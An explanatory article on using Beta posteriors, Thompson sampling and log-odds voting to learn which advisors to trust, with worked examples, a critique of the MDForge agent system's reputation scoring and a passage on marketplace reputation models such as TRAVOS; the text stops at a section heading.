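# Learning which advisors to trust from their track records: Beta distributions, Thompson sampling and retrospective recalibration

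## Track records, Beta distributions and Thompson sampling

A track record is a count of how often a source's past answers turned out right. Learning from track records means using these counts to decide whom to ask next and how much to believe the answer. This is useful when people act on answers they cannot check first. For example, a hospital collects several doctors' readings of the same scan, a buyer in an online market hears about a seller from other buyers, and a software company has one language model grade another's work. An *advisor* is any such source, whether a person, a test or a program. An advisor's *reliability* is the probability that its answer is correct, which is unknown at the start.

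A system usually needs advice from the first day, before it can test its advisors, so it has to learn which ones to trust from the same answers it acts on. Asking a little-known advisor may waste a question, but the system can't build a track record for an advisor it never asks. Statisticians call this the *multi-armed bandit* problem, after a gambler who faces several slot machines ("one-armed bandits") with unknown payouts. Each advisor is an arm, and a correct answer is a payout.

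### Counting right and wrong answers

A best guess at an advisor's reliability is not enough, because the system also has to keep track of how uncertain the guess is. The usual way to hold both is a *Beta distribution*, a curve over the values from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two positive numbers, α and β. For a reliability p, the height of the curve is proportional to

pᵅ⁻¹ × (1 − p)ᵝ⁻¹

When α = β = 1, the curve is flat, so every reliability is equally likely. Beta(1, 1) is the usual *prior*, the belief before any evidence.

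Suppose the advisor then gives s right answers and f wrong ones. If its reliability is p and its answers are independent, that record has probability pˢ × (1 − p)ᶠ. Applying Bayes' rule means multiplying the prior by this probability, which keeps the prior's form and adds s and f to its exponents. The *posterior*, the belief after the evidence, is therefore Beta(α + s, β + f). Each right answer adds 1 to α and each wrong answer adds 1 to β, so the system needs to store only α and β.

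The mean of the distribution is α/(α + β). This is the *trust estimate*, the probability that the system should give to the advisor's next answer being right. The variance is

αβ / ((α + β)² × (α + β + 1))

and it shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of answers on record.

An advisor with 4 right answers out of 5 and another with 80 out of 100 have both been right 80% of the time. From a flat prior, the first record gives Beta(5, 2), with a mean of 0.71 and a standard deviation of 0.16. The second gives Beta(81, 21), with a mean of 0.79 and a standard deviation of 0.04. The chance that the advisor's reliability is below 0.6 is 23% for the first and less than one in ten thousand for the second. A system that needs one dependable answer today should therefore ask the second advisor. But the first has a 36% chance of being the more reliable of the two, so a system with many questions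 still to come has good reason to test it further.

This way of recording trust is common in computing. *A Survey on Trust Modeling from a Bayesian Perspective* (Liu, 2018) describes a family of models that count successful and failed interactions between software agents in a network, in place of right and wrong answers. When outcomes have more than two grades, the models use the Dirichlet distribution, with one count per grade. Liu also points out that the basic version assumes each agent's reliability is constant. If reliability drifts, the system has to discount old evidence. The counts also reduce each advisor to a single number. A doctor who reads chest scans well and skin lesions badly needs two records, because an average would understate the first skill and overstate the second.

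### Whom to ask next

In 1933 William R. Thompson published a paper in *Biometrika* on comparing two unknown probabilities, with clinical trials in mind: how should an experimenter divide patients between two treatments while the evidence on both is still coming in? The answer, *Thompson sampling*, carries over to advisors directly:

1. For each advisor, draw one value at random from its current posterior.
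2. Put the question to the advisor with the highest draw.
3. When the correct answer becomes known, add 1 to that advisor's α or β.
4. Repeat with the next question.

Each draw is a plausible value of the advisor's reliability, not a simulated answer. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) warns against this common confusion.

Suppose an established advisor has 40 right answers out of 50, so its posterior is Beta(41, 11) and its trust estimate is 0.79. A newcomer with no record starts at Beta(1, 1), with a trust estimate of 0.50. The newcomer's draw is equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 1, so if the established advisor's draw is x, the newcomer beats it with probability 1 − x. Averaging over x gives 1 − 41/52 = 11/52, so the newcomer gets the question about 21% of the time.

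After that, the newcomer's chances move fast. With the established advisor's record held still, they are:

| Newcomer's record | Posterior | Trust estimate | Chance of getting the next question |
|---|---|---|---|
| no answers yet | Beta(1, 1) | 0.50 | 21% |
| 1 right | Beta(2, 1) | 0.67 | 37.5% |
| 2 right | Beta(3, 1) | 0.75 | 50% |
| 3 right | Beta(4, 1) | 0.80 | 60% |
| 1 right, 1 wrong | Beta(2, 2) | 0.50 | 12% |
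| 1 wrong | Beta(1, 2) | 0.33 | 4.8% |
| 2 wrong | Beta(1, 3) | 0.25 | 1.2% |

A newcomer that gets its only question wrong waits about 21 questions, on average, for another try. After two wrong answers, the average wait is about 87 questions. This is harsh on a good advisor with an unlucky start, but the advisor always has some chance of being chosen again.

Each percentage in the last column is also the probability, given the records and the flat prior, that the newcomer is the better advisor. Russo and colleagues explain that, in general, Thompson sampling chooses each option with a probability equal to the probability that it is the best one. So it keeps trying advisors who might be best and gradually drops those who almost certainly are not.

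Sending a question to the untested newcomer loses an expected 0.79 − 0.50 = 0.29 correct answers. This loss is the *exploration cost*. But the newcomer may turn out to be better than the established advisor. Averaged over both posteriors, and counting zero wherever the newcomer is worse, its possible advantage is 0.024 correct answers per question. Even if a single question could settle the newcomer's reliability for good, it would take about 12 further questions to make up this loss. A single question can't settle it, and the newcomer needs three right answers in a row before its trust estimate overtakes the established advisor's.

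Exploring this newcomer is therefore a loss with a dozen questions left, but well worth doing with thousands left. Thompson sampling doesn't account for how many questions remain. Russo and colleagues list this among its weaknesses, because a gambler who has time for fewer plays than there are machines should stick with the best of the first few they try.

Another weakness of Thompson sampling is that it never chooses an option solely for the information it would provide. Russo and colleagues describe a problem in which exactly one of many options pays out, and one extra option never pays the most but reveals at once which of the others does. Thompson sampling only picks options that might be best, so it never tries the extra one and instead tests the others one by one. It would likewise pass over an expensive audit that would expose all the bad advisors in a day but that nobody would want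 as a regular advisor.

A simpler rule, the *greedy* rule, always asks the advisor with the highest trust estimate. In the example, it would try the newcomer only if the established advisor's estimate fell below 0.50, which would take 31 wrong answers in a row. Russo and colleagues simulated three options with success rates of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, running each rule ten thousand times for a thousand rounds. The greedy rule sometimes kept choosing a poor option permanently. Two early successes for the worst option were enough, because the estimates for the untried options stayed at 0.5. Thompson sampling ended on the best option in the overwhelming majority of runs.

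*Epsilon-greedy* choice is a crude fix for this. With some small probability ε it asks an advisor at random, and otherwise it acts greedily. At ε = 0.1, the newcomer gets 5% of the questions whether its only answer so far was right or wrong. This method wastes more questions when there are more candidates. Russo and colleagues describe a case with three options, which have succeeded in 600 of 1,000 tries, 400 of 1,000 and 2 of 5. Thompson sampling chooses them with probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18. Epsilon-greedy choice keeps testing the second option as often as the barely tried third, although 1,000 tries are already enough to rule out the second as the best option.

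*Upper confidence bound* (UCB) rules ask the advisor whose reliability could plausibly be highest, given its record. If the bound is the 95th percentile of the posterior, the newcomer starts at 0.95 against 0.87 for the established advisor, so it is certain to get the question. A wrong answer lowers the newcomer's bound to 0.78, and the next question goes to the established advisor, while a right answer raises the bound to 0.97. The rule involves no randomness, but someone has to decide how high to set the bound.

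The flat prior is also a choice. Suppose past newcomers have mostly had reliabilities around 0.7, and the system starts the next one at Beta(7, 3). Thompson sampling then gives that newcomer 30% of the questions rather than 21%, and the expected loss on each of those questions is 0.09 of a correct answer rather than 0.29. Russo and colleagues make the same point about online advertisements, whose click rates are nearly always below 5%. A flat prior ignores this knowledge, and in their simulations it increased losses and delayed learning.

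### What learning must cost

To compare such rules, researchers use *regret*: the total loss relative to always asking the best advisor. If Δᵢ is the gap in reliability between advisor i and the best one, the expected regret after T questions is

R(T) = Σᵢ Δᵢ × (expected number of questions that went to advisor i)

If two advisors are correct with probabilities 0.8 and 0.6, each question sent to the weaker one loses an average of 0.2 correct answers. Choosing by coin toss loses about 1,000 correct answers over 10,000 questions. Epsilon-greedy choice with ε = 0.1 loses about 100 over the same number of questions, even after it has identified the better advisor, because it keeps sending 5% of them to the other one. In both cases regret grows in proportion to the number of questions, T.

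How much better could any rule do? Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins answered this in 1985. Consider all rules that do reasonably well on every problem, in the sense that their regret grows more slowly than any power of T. Lai and Robbins proved that every such rule must, in the long run, put at least

ln T / K(q, p*)

questions to a weaker advisor of reliability q, where p* is the best advisor's reliability and

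K(q, p*) = q ln(q/p*) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p*))

K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It measures how much evidence one answer from the weaker advisor gives, on average, that its reliability is q and not p*. When q and p* are close, each answer gives little evidence, so the system needs many answers.

For advisors with accuracies of 0.6 and 0.8, K is 0.6 ln(0.75) + 0.4 ln(2), or about 0.105. The weaker advisor must therefore receive about 9.6 ln T questions, which loses about 1.9 ln T correct answers. Taken at face value, these formulas give 88 questions and 18 lost answers when T is 10,000. When T is a million, they give 132 questions and 26 lost answers, so raising T a hundredfold adds only eight lost answers.

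For most of its history, few people used Thompson sampling, and nobody knew whether it came close to this limit. Chapelle and Li called it "surprisingly unpopular in the literature" in *An Empirical Evaluation of Thompson Sampling* and found it highly competitive on simulated and real data. Agrawal and Goyal (2011) first proved that its regret grows only logarithmically, in *Analysis of Thompson Sampling for the multi-armed bandit problem*. For two advisors with gap Δ, their bound is of order ln T/Δ + 1/Δ³.

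The hard part of the proof is the reverse of the newcomer case above, where the best advisor is the one with no record yet. Its draws are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a weaker advisor with a long record beats it with a probability close to the weaker advisor's own reliability, however long that record grows. UCB rules avoid this by giving an untried advisor a large bonus. Agrawal and Goyal had to show that Thompson sampling doesn't pass over the best advisor for too long.

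Their result describes the shape of the regret curve, but its constants are very loose. The first stage of the proof alone allows the weaker advisor 24 ln T/Δ² questions. With a gap Δ of 0.2 and T = 10,000 questions, that is about 5,500, more than the roughly 5,000 it would get by coin toss. Kaufmann, Korda and Munos (2012), in *Thompson Sampling*, proved that for yes/no outcomes the regret of Thompson sampling grows at exactly the rate of the Lai–Robbins limit, so no rule in the class that limit covers can beat it in the long run.

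Kaufmann and colleagues' guarantee includes an added constant that depends on the reliabilities and may be large, and the Lai–Robbins lower bound holds only as T tends to infinity. In Kaufmann and colleagues' simulations with ten options, some rules had average regret below that bound even after 20,000 rounds. For a system with only fifty questions to ask, 1.9 ln T therefore indicates how regret grows but should not be used to estimate its total.

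The simulations are better evidence for practical horizons, and they favour Thompson sampling. In two-option problems with success rates of 0.2 against 0.25 and of 0.8 against 0.9, it had lower regret over 10,000 rounds than a refined UCB rule that also reaches the theoretical limit, and all the rules that reach that limit did much better than ordinary UCB. Tuning can change the ranking, though. When Russo and colleagues simulated a system that recommends 10 items out of 50, Thompson sampling had a cumulative regret of 183 and the standard UCB rule had 711, but a UCB rule with its bound tuned to that problem had 160.

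When two advisors are nearly equal, the terms with Δ in the denominator become very large, even though mistaking one advisor for the other does little harm. *Further Optimal Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling* (2012) gives a regret bound of order √(NT ln T) for N advisors that holds regardless of the gaps between them.

All of these guarantees assume that the reward "is observed immediately after playing the arm," as Agrawal and Goyal put it. For an advisor, this means that the system learns whether an answer was right before it asks the next question. A delay does limited harm. Agrawal and Goyal note that Thompson sampling handled late feedback better than competing methods in Chapelle and Li's experiments, perhaps because a randomised rule is unlikely to keep repeating the same early mistake until feedback arrives. If the correct answer never comes, however, the third step of the procedure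 has nothing to count, and the theorems no longer apply.

### Combining several answers

So far each question has gone to a single advisor. Many systems ask several advisors the same question and combine their answers, which is called *pooling*. If the system hears from every advisor and later sees the correct answer, it can update all their track records at once, and exploration costs nothing beyond the advisors' fees. Liu and Etesami (2025), in *Online Mixture of Experts*, study a setup of this kind with language models as the advisors. All the models answer, a person or an oracle scores every answer, and the system adjusts its voting rule as it goes.

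For yes/no questions the right way to pool follows from Bayes' rule. Suppose "yes" and "no" are equally likely beforehand, and the advisors make their mistakes independently. An advisor with reliability p says "yes" with probability p if the truth is "yes", and with probability 1 − p if the truth is "no". Its "yes" therefore multiplies the odds of "yes" by p/(1 − p), and its "no" divides them by the same amount. With several advisors the factors multiply:

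odds of "yes" = (product of p/(1 − p) over those who say "yes") ÷ (product of p/(1 − p) over those who say "no")

Taking logarithms turns this into a weighted vote in which each advisor's weight is ln(p/(1 − p)), its log-odds. Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush showed in 1982 that no other rule makes fewer errors under these assumptions. An advisor with p = 0.5 has weight zero, and one with p below 0.5 has a negative weight, so its "yes" counts as evidence for "no".

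Suppose an advisor who is right with probability 0.9 says "yes" and two advisors who are each right with probability 0.6 say "no". The odds in favor of "yes" are 9 ÷ (1.5 × 1.5) = 4, so "yes" is correct with probability 0.80. Matching the accuracy of the 0.9 advisor alone by simple majority vote would take about forty independent advisors at 0.6.

Now suppose the system has underrated the good advisor and holds a trust estimate of 0.65. With the same advisors and answers, the calculation now gives odds of 1.86 ÷ 2.25 = 0.83 and a probability of 0.45, so the system answers "no". The error in trust has caused a *decision error*. The answer switches at a trust estimate of about 0.69, so an estimate of 0.75 would also be badly off but would not change the answer.

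With correct estimates, the pooled answer of these three advisors is always the good advisor's answer, which is right 90% of the time. With the estimate at 0.65, any two of them can outvote the third, and accuracy falls to 79%. The loss comes entirely from the 18% of questions on which the other two both disagree with the good advisor.

With a flat prior, the estimated reliability of an advisor whose true reliability is 0.9 starts below the 0.69 threshold and is still below it after one right answer. The chance that it remains below the threshold is 8% after five observed outcomes, 7% after ten and 1% after twenty. Such underestimates are therefore mostly a problem when records are short, as they are in a system that has just started.

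Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, examine how the optimal rule changes when reliabilities are estimated from k right answers out of m. No single rule is then best for every possible set of true reliabilities. Putting k/m into the log-odds formula gives an advisor with 3 right answers out of 3 an infinite weight. For very short records, they analyse the cautious weight k/m − 1/2, which is always finite but can't make full use of one outstanding advisor in a large group.

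The Bayesian version is simpler, and Berend and Kontorovich show that it has an optimal rule. If each advisor has its own Beta posterior, the probability that its next answer is right is the posterior mean, so that mean is the trust estimate used in the formula. The weight becomes ln(α/β). An advisor that was right 3 times out of 3 gets a weight of ln 4, which is large, but other advisors can still outvote it. This is why the system uses a random draw from the posterior when choosing whom to ask and the posterior mean when deciding what to believe.

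The guarantee that log-odds weights are best holds for questions with two possible answers, but Liu and Etesami note that it does not carry over to questions with more. The formula also assumes that advisors are independent, which Berend and Kontorovich call the only truly restrictive assumption in the setup (a lopsided prior for "yes" is easy to estimate and add). Three independent advisors at 0.7 who agree are right with probability 0.93. If all three got their answer from the same place, the probability is only 0.70. The formula gives 0.93 in both cases, and the Beta counts don't reveal the difference because each advisor's own record looks the same.

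### When past scores need revising

A system that eventually sees the correct answer has an *observed outcome* for each piece of advice. If the advisor's reliability also stays fixed, the system never has to revisit old scores. Russo and colleagues write the posterior as the prior multiplied by one factor for each past observation, so the order of the observations doesn't matter. Forty right answers and ten wrong ones give Beta(41, 11) whether the mistakes came early or late, and regardless of what the system thought of the advisor at the time.

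The remaining problem is that some outcomes arrive late. If an advisor has answered ten questions and the truth is known for seven, the posterior should count only those seven, and the other three should be added when their outcomes arrive. The posterior is then exactly what it would have been without the delay. The delay harms only the decisions made in the meantime, because the system has fewer outcomes to base them on.

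*Retrospective recalibration* means using later evidence to re-score past advice and so revise trust estimates. It becomes important when the correct answers to some or all questions stay hidden. The system then has to score its advisors against an *inferred outcome*, its own estimate of the truth, which it usually gets by pooling their answers. Each of these scores therefore depends on the trust estimates the system held at the time.

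Of the same three advisors, A is the good one, and B and C are the others. On one question, A says "yes", B and C say "no", and the system trusts A at 0.65. Pooling gives "no", so the system records A as wrong and B and C as right. Some weeks later, evidence from other questions raises its trust in A to 0.9. The system's formula now gives "yes" a probability of 0.80 on the old question, so all three records are probably wrong.

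Fractional counts reduce the problem but don't remove it. The system could have added 0.45 to A's count of right answers and 0.55 to its count of wrong ones, but given the later evidence, it should have added 0.80 and 0.20. It can correct these entries only if it kept a log of each advisor's answer to each question, because the two running totals that were enough for observed outcomes don't contain that information.

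Errors of this kind may persist however much data the system collects. Suppose it starts with equal trust in A, B and C and scores each by whether it agreed with the majority. A, whose true reliability is 0.9, agrees with the majority 82% of the time. B and C, whose true reliability is 0.6, each agree with it 76% of the time. With trust estimates of 0.82, 0.76 and 0.76, B and C together still outvote A, so the pooled answer remains the majority answer and the scores keep matching the estimates. After a million questions, the system can have very little uncertainty in its estimates and still be only 79% accurate, when following A alone would give 90%. Re-scoring the whole log with the same estimates and the same all-or-nothing verdicts would change nothing, because the estimates already agree with the verdicts.

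Scoring by agreement is nevertheless common, because agreement is often all a system can measure. In the model of *Towards Group Learning* (2022), judges assign log-odds weights to experts whose competence is unknown, and each judge estimates an expert's competence from how often the two expect to agree. But agreement is a distorted measure of reliability. A judge who is right 80% of the time and an independent expert who is right 90% of the time agree on only 74% of yes/no questions. A judge who took 74% as the expert's reliability would underestimate the expert because of the judge's own mistakes.

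One remedy, which is the idea behind expectation-maximization, is to re-estimate the reliabilities and the hidden answers together until neither changes, using probabilities for the answers rather than treating them as settled. Another is to find out the truth for a few well-chosen questions. In the example, A disagrees with all the others on 18% of the questions and is right on four out of five of those. Checking ten of them would, on average, show A right eight times and the majority right twice.

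## Software experts scored over five trials

MDForge, a system published in June 2026, uses language-model agents to write molecular dynamics simulations, which follow the motion of atoms over time. The simulations are meant to calculate how tightly a small "guest" molecule binds inside a larger "host". Checking the agents' work is slow because each trial covers four guests, and each guest takes about two hours on a graphics processor. MDForge stops after five trials that produce runnable code, so its advisors build very short track records.

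The advisors are three software experts. One covers the force field, the equations for the forces between atoms. Another covers sampling, which includes how long the simulation runs and how it moves the guest out of the host. The third covers analysis, which turns the simulation's output into a binding energy. All three run on the same language model, by default Claude Opus 4.7, so they may make the same mistakes. Each has a Beta posterior over its reliability, and MDForge calls the trust estimate from this posterior the expert's *reputation*.

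### Votes before and after a run

A task goes through these steps:

1. The experts search the web, discuss the task and recommend a design.
2. A coding agent writes a pipeline of four programs, which prepare the molecules, bring them to a stable temperature and density, run the long simulation and analyse the result.
3. An automatic check looks for basic faults. If it finds any, the pipeline goes back to the coding agent without reaching the experts.
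4. An engineer agent fixes bugs. It may not change the scientific method.
5. Each expert reviews the pipeline and votes.
6. The engineer agent runs the pipeline.
7. Each expert reviews the results, votes again and proposes changes for the next trial.

Each vote is "pass", "uncertain" or "fail", and comes with a confidence between 0 and 1 and a list of concerns. MDForge weights the votes by reputation and merges them into one critique specifying the part of the pipeline to change. In one trial, the analysis program reported that neighbouring stages of the simulation overlapped too little to give a reliable energy. The analysis expert proposed a safeguard, and the coding agent added it with a one-line edit.

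### What counts as a right answer

MDForge defines reliability as agreement between an expert's earlier vote and the outcome, but its update rule compares the expert's votes from before and after the simulation run. If the two votes are consistent, the expert's α goes up by 1. Otherwise, its β goes up by 1. The simulation therefore affects the score only by changing the expert's later vote.

In the second vote, each expert judges its own part of the simulation. This helps because a simulation can fail from poor sampling even when the force field was a good choice, and a single verdict on the whole run would then count against an expert who had been right. The vote also draws on evidence, including the simulation's diagnostics and, for the four training guests, the gap between calculated and measured binding energies.

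But the score rewards experts for not changing their votes. Suppose one expert is right 80% of the time before a run and always right afterwards, so its two votes match in 80% of trials. Another is right only half the time but never changes its vote, so its votes always match. After five trials, the first expert has a 33% chance of a perfect record and the second is certain to have one, so the system ends up giving the most weight to the expert that learns nothing from the results.

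MDForge's developers state that an expert's reputation converges to its true reliability as observations accumulate. Under this update it converges to the rate at which the expert agrees with itself. If the first vote is right with probability a, the second with probability b, and their errors are independent, that rate is

ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

This equals a when b = 1, so the claim holds if the second vote is always right. With a = 0.8 and b = 0.9, the rate is 0.74.

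In practice the errors are unlikely to be independent, because the same model casts both votes under the same instructions. The analysis expert's instructions include the range in which the binding energy of one well-known guest should fall. If such an expectation is wrong, the expert can make the same mistake before and after the run, and the repeated mistake will count as a success.

Scoring advisors against each other has a different bias. *Deliberative Curation* (2026) simulates a protocol for knowledge bases maintained by several software agents, and counts a vote as correct if it matches the reputation-weighted majority. A good expert that often disagrees with weaker experts therefore loses reputation. MDForge doesn't penalize an expert for disagreeing, as long as it holds the same view after the run.

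MDForge could also use the laboratory measurements directly, for example by counting a "pass" as right only if the pipeline ranked the training guests well. That would remove the circularity, but a test on four guests is crude. They form only six pairs, and a random ranking orders at least five of them correctly one time in six.

### How little five trials teach

Even with perfect scoring, five trials would leave a lot of doubt. Starting from a flat prior, an expert with 5 right votes out of 5 has the posterior Beta(6, 1), whose mean is 0.86. The chance that the expert's reliability is below x is x⁶, so the one-sided 95% lower bound is the sixth root of 0.05, or 0.61. An expert with a perfect record could therefore still be wrong more than a third of the time. Among three experts who are each right 60% of the time, there is a 22% chance that at least one gets all five right.

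An expert with 3 right out of 5 has the posterior Beta(4, 3) and a trust estimate of 0.57. In a Thompson draw against the expert with the perfect record, it wins with probability

(4 × 5 × 6) / (10 × 11 × 12) = 1/11

or about 9%.

These figures depend heavily on the prior. The table compares the flat prior with two priors with a mean of 0.7, one worth ten answers and one worth a hundred.

| Prior | Trust estimate after 5 of 5 | 95% lower bound after 5 of 5 | Trust estimate after 3 of 5 | Chance that the 3-of-5 expert wins the draw |
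|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 0.86 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 9% |
| Beta(7, 3) | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 19% |
| Beta(70, 30) | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 38% |

Under Beta(7, 3), the gap between the two trust estimates falls from 0.29 to 0.13. The lower bound hardly moves, because the stronger prior lowers the estimate but narrows the spread around it. Under Beta(70, 30), five trials make almost no difference to how the system treats the two experts.

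The choice of prior matters much less over a long run. Russo and colleagues simulated a system that recommends 100 items out of 1,000. Over 20,000 rounds, Thompson sampling's total regret was 72 with a prior that matched the items and 82 with a flat prior. MDForge doesn't collect enough later evidence to correct a bad prior in this way.

A strong prior therefore needs evidence of its own, which would most naturally come from earlier tasks. The MDForge paper describes the reputations as a slow loop that runs across tasks, and it tests the system on three hosts. If records carry over between hosts, each expert could have up to 15 scored pairs of votes by the end. Those records help only if skill carries over too, and an expert who chooses good force fields for one host may do badly on a host with different chemistry.

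The short records also limit the effect of the weights. Suppose one expert is right 90% of the time and the other two 60%, the scoring is perfect, and all three vote "pass" or "fail" with equal confidence. If votes count in proportion to trust estimates, the best expert can outvote the other two only if its estimate is larger than theirs combined. Starting from a flat prior, even if the best expert gets all five trials right, it can outvote the others only if they get at most 3 of their 10 combined trials right. Five trials give the best expert enough weight to outvote the other two only 4% of the time.

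Log-odds weights of ln(α/β) would let it do so 72% of the time, which is much closer to how the system should vote if it knew the true reliabilities. But a short record can also make a weaker expert look more reliable than it is. Under the same rule, there is a 23% chance that one of the two weaker experts can outvote the other two experts.

Equal weights are a serious alternative with only five observations per expert, because fitted weights vary more from sample to sample. *Getting more wisdom from the crowd* describes a simple average as reasonable when a decision maker knows little about the judges, and reviews evidence that averages often do better than weights fitted by regression. Weighting by past performance improves on equal weights in some studies of human experts, but those studies score people on similar tasks with known answers.

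MDForge's developers accept that five trials are too few for the reputations to converge. They describe the update as a mild correction that stops an obviously bad expert from counting as much as reliable ones. Five trials are enough for that, since an expert who is right 0 times out of 5 gets a trust estimate of 0.14, compared with 0.86 for one who is right all 5 times. Distinguishing a good expert from an average one takes a longer record.

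### Results without a test of the weights

The developers tested MDForge on three hosts from SAMPL, a series of prediction challenges with measured binding energies. For each host, the system learned from four guests and then ranked the rest by predicted binding strength. The developers scored the rankings with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, so a random ranking scores about 0 and a perfect one scores 1. Of five trials, they selected the one that scored best on the four training guests.

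| Host | Held-out guests | MDForge, selected trial | MDForge, average of five trials | Best rival agent design, average of five trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CB[7] | 10 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| OAH | 5 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.12 |
| CBClip | 6 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.20 |

The averages are the fairer comparison because they don't depend on which trial is selected, and MDForge has the highest average on all three hosts. The samples are small, though. With five held-out guests, a τ of 0.20 means that six pairs are in the right order and four are in the wrong order. Later trials also didn't always improve on earlier ones. On OAH, the first two trials scored 0.40 and the last three scored 0.20, and the selection rule chose one of the last three.

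On CB[7], a standard pipeline built by human specialists scored 0.68, and one that a non-expert in chemistry assembled with AI help scored 0.47. The developers then used MDForge's CB[7] pipeline to rank ten new guests. In the laboratory, the top-ranked guest, bromantane, bound about four times as tightly as the reference compound, itself an extremely strong binder. They did not test the other nine, so the rest of the ranking is unconfirmed.

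The ablations don't show how much of this comes from the reputations. In them, the developers reran the system on CB[7] without the experts' debate, without the diagnostics from each stage of the pipeline, or without both. With the debate but no stage diagnostics, τ reached 0.47 in the third trial and then fell to 0.16, because the coding agent could not tell a good edit from a harmful one and discarded a working pipeline. The other two reduced versions stayed near 0.20, while the full system climbed from 0.20 to 0.56. Token costs were similar throughout, at $68 to $78.

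These tests are good evidence for combining debate with diagnostics. None of them compares reputation weights with equal weights while keeping the rest of the system the same, so the gains can't be attributed to the reputations. A large effect from reputations is also unlikely given the timing, because τ on CB[7] had already risen from 0.20 to 0.33 by the second trial. If the experts started from a flat prior, each had only one scored pair of votes at that point, and a reputation of either 0.67 or 0.33. With proportional weights and equal confidence, no expert could yet outvote the other two.

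### Posterior means and random draws

MDForge sets each expert's reputation to the posterior mean by default, and its main results come from this version. A variant uses Thompson sampling, drawing a new reputation from each expert's posterior in every trial.

The default makes sense because all three experts vote in every trial. MDForge receives each expert's two votes whatever weight it gives them, so a random weight provides no more information about an expert than a fixed one would. Random draws are useful when a system can ask only one advisor, because the draw then determines whose record grows. Russo and colleagues call Thompson sampling a poor fit for problems that need little active exploration, where greedier rules usually do better.

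Using draws in a vote also lowers accuracy. Suppose the expert with 5 right out of 5 votes "fail", the one with 3 out of 5 votes "pass", and the third is uncertain. If the scores are sound and the errors independent, the first expert is right with probability 0.82. A system that uses posterior means always follows the first expert. One that uses draws follows the second 9% of the time, which lowers its accuracy on such disagreements to 76%. The draws provide no extra information about the experts, because the system records both votes either way.

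Besides their weighted vote, Liu and Etesami propose an algorithm that does explore, for use with committees of language models. It uses upper confidence bounds to eliminate weaker choices step by step, so uncertainty about the choices affects which ones it tries next.

Random draws could still help MDForge indirectly. The weights influence which criticism the coding agent acts on, and so which pipeline it tries next. If the same expert always prevails, the system may keep refining one kind of design, and an occasional draw in another expert's favour would lead it to try a different kind. This would explore pipelines rather than experts, and each detour would use one of only five trials. Random draws would make more sense if MDForge could run hundreds of trials, or if it could consult only one expert per trial.

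## Marketplace witnesses checked against later outcomes

MDForge scores each expert against the same expert's later vote. A buyer in an online market, typically a software agent, has a better check because it can deal with a seller that other buyers have described and see how the deal turns out. These other buyers are the advisors, and researchers often call them *witnesses*. A witness usually reports a pair of counts, such as 15 good deals and 46 bad ones. The buyer uses these to estimate the seller's *success rate*, the chance that the next deal goes well. The buyer must learn both how good each seller is and how much to believe each witness.

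### Adding up feedback

*The Beta Reputation System* (Jøsang and Ismail, 2002) gave the standard method for combining such counts. After each deal, the buyer sends a central service two numbers, r for satisfaction and s for dissatisfaction. These needn't be whole numbers, so a partly satisfactory deal can count as 0.5 of each. The service adds up all buyers' reports on a seller to get totals R and S, and describes the seller's success rate by Beta(R + 1, S + 1). Adding the reports is correct as long as they are independent, which requires, among other things, that no deal is counted twice.

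Some raters deserve less weight than others, so the service can discount a rater's feedback by the rater's own reputation. If the rater has R positive and S negative points, a report of (r, s) shrinks to

r′ = 2Rr / D and s′ = 2Rs / D, where D = (S + 2)(r + s + 2) + 2R

A report of one good deal counts as 0.5 of a deal if the rater's record is (3, 0), as 0.29 if it is (3, 3), and as almost exactly 1 if it is (1000, 0). A rater with no record has no influence. The formula also limits the effect of exaggeration, because the discounted counts can't add up to more than 2R/(S + 2), however many deals a rater claims to have made. This limit is 3 for a rater with a record of (3, 0).

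The weakness in Jøsang and Ismail's design is that it uses the rater's reputation as a trading partner for R and S, and never checks whether the rater's past reports were true. Reports from a seller who always delivers on time but slanders every competitor therefore get full weight.

In 2004, Andrew Whitby, Jøsang and Jadwiga Indulska added a filter that removes ratings far from those of the majority. It works only while most witnesses are honest, which may not be the case for a seller with few customers, because the only people with anything to report may be those with a reason to lie.

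Language-model agents in *Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents* (2026) still use simple addition. Each agent multiplies its witnesses' counts by a discount and adds them to its own. It accepts reports only from witnesses that it already trusts or whose reports don't deviate too far.

### How TRAVOS checks a witness

TRAVOS, a trust model that Teacy, Patel and colleagues (2006), in *TRAVOS*, designed for software agents that buy services from each other, judges witnesses by what happened after their earlier reports. The buyer goes through these steps:

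1. It counts its own good and bad deals with the seller and forms a Beta posterior from a flat prior.
2. It calculates its *confidence*, the share of the posterior that lies within a margin ε of the mean.
3. If its confidence reaches a set threshold, it relies on its own experience and asks nobody.
4. Otherwise it collects reports from witnesses and works out how accurate each one is likely to be.
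5. It weakens each report according to that accuracy, adds the remaining counts to its own, and takes the mean.

The fourth step is difficult because a single outcome can't show whether a report was accurate. If a witness puts a seller's success rate at 0.7 and the next deal fails, the witness may still be right, since three deals in ten should fail. The buyer will also seldom see exactly the same report twice, so TRAVOS groups similar reports. It divides the range from 0 to 1 into five bins of width 0.2 and finds the bin that contains the mean of the new report. Then it looks up every deal the buyer made after this witness had given a report in that bin, about any seller. If g of those deals succeeded and b failed, the success rate after such reports has the posterior Beta(g + 1, b + 1). TRAVOS takes the posterior probability that this rate lies in the bin as ρ, the probability that the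 new report is accurate.

In the fifth step TRAVOS pulls the report toward the flat prior, which has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.289. If the report has mean E and standard deviation σ, the new values are

E′ = 0.5 + ρ(E − 0.5) and σ′ = 0.289 + ρ(σ − 0.289)

The buyer then finds the Beta distribution with this mean and standard deviation. Its parameters are α = E′M and β = (1 − E′)M, where M = E′(1 − E′)/σ′² − 1. The buyer subtracts 1 from each parameter to get the counts to add. These are the report's full counts when ρ = 1 and zero when ρ = 0.

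Teacy and colleagues adjust the standard deviation rather than the counts because this cuts large claims more than small ones. A witness with ρ = 0.78 who claims 4,000 good deals and 1,000 bad ones gets credit for about 39 deals in total.

### A buyer and three witnesses

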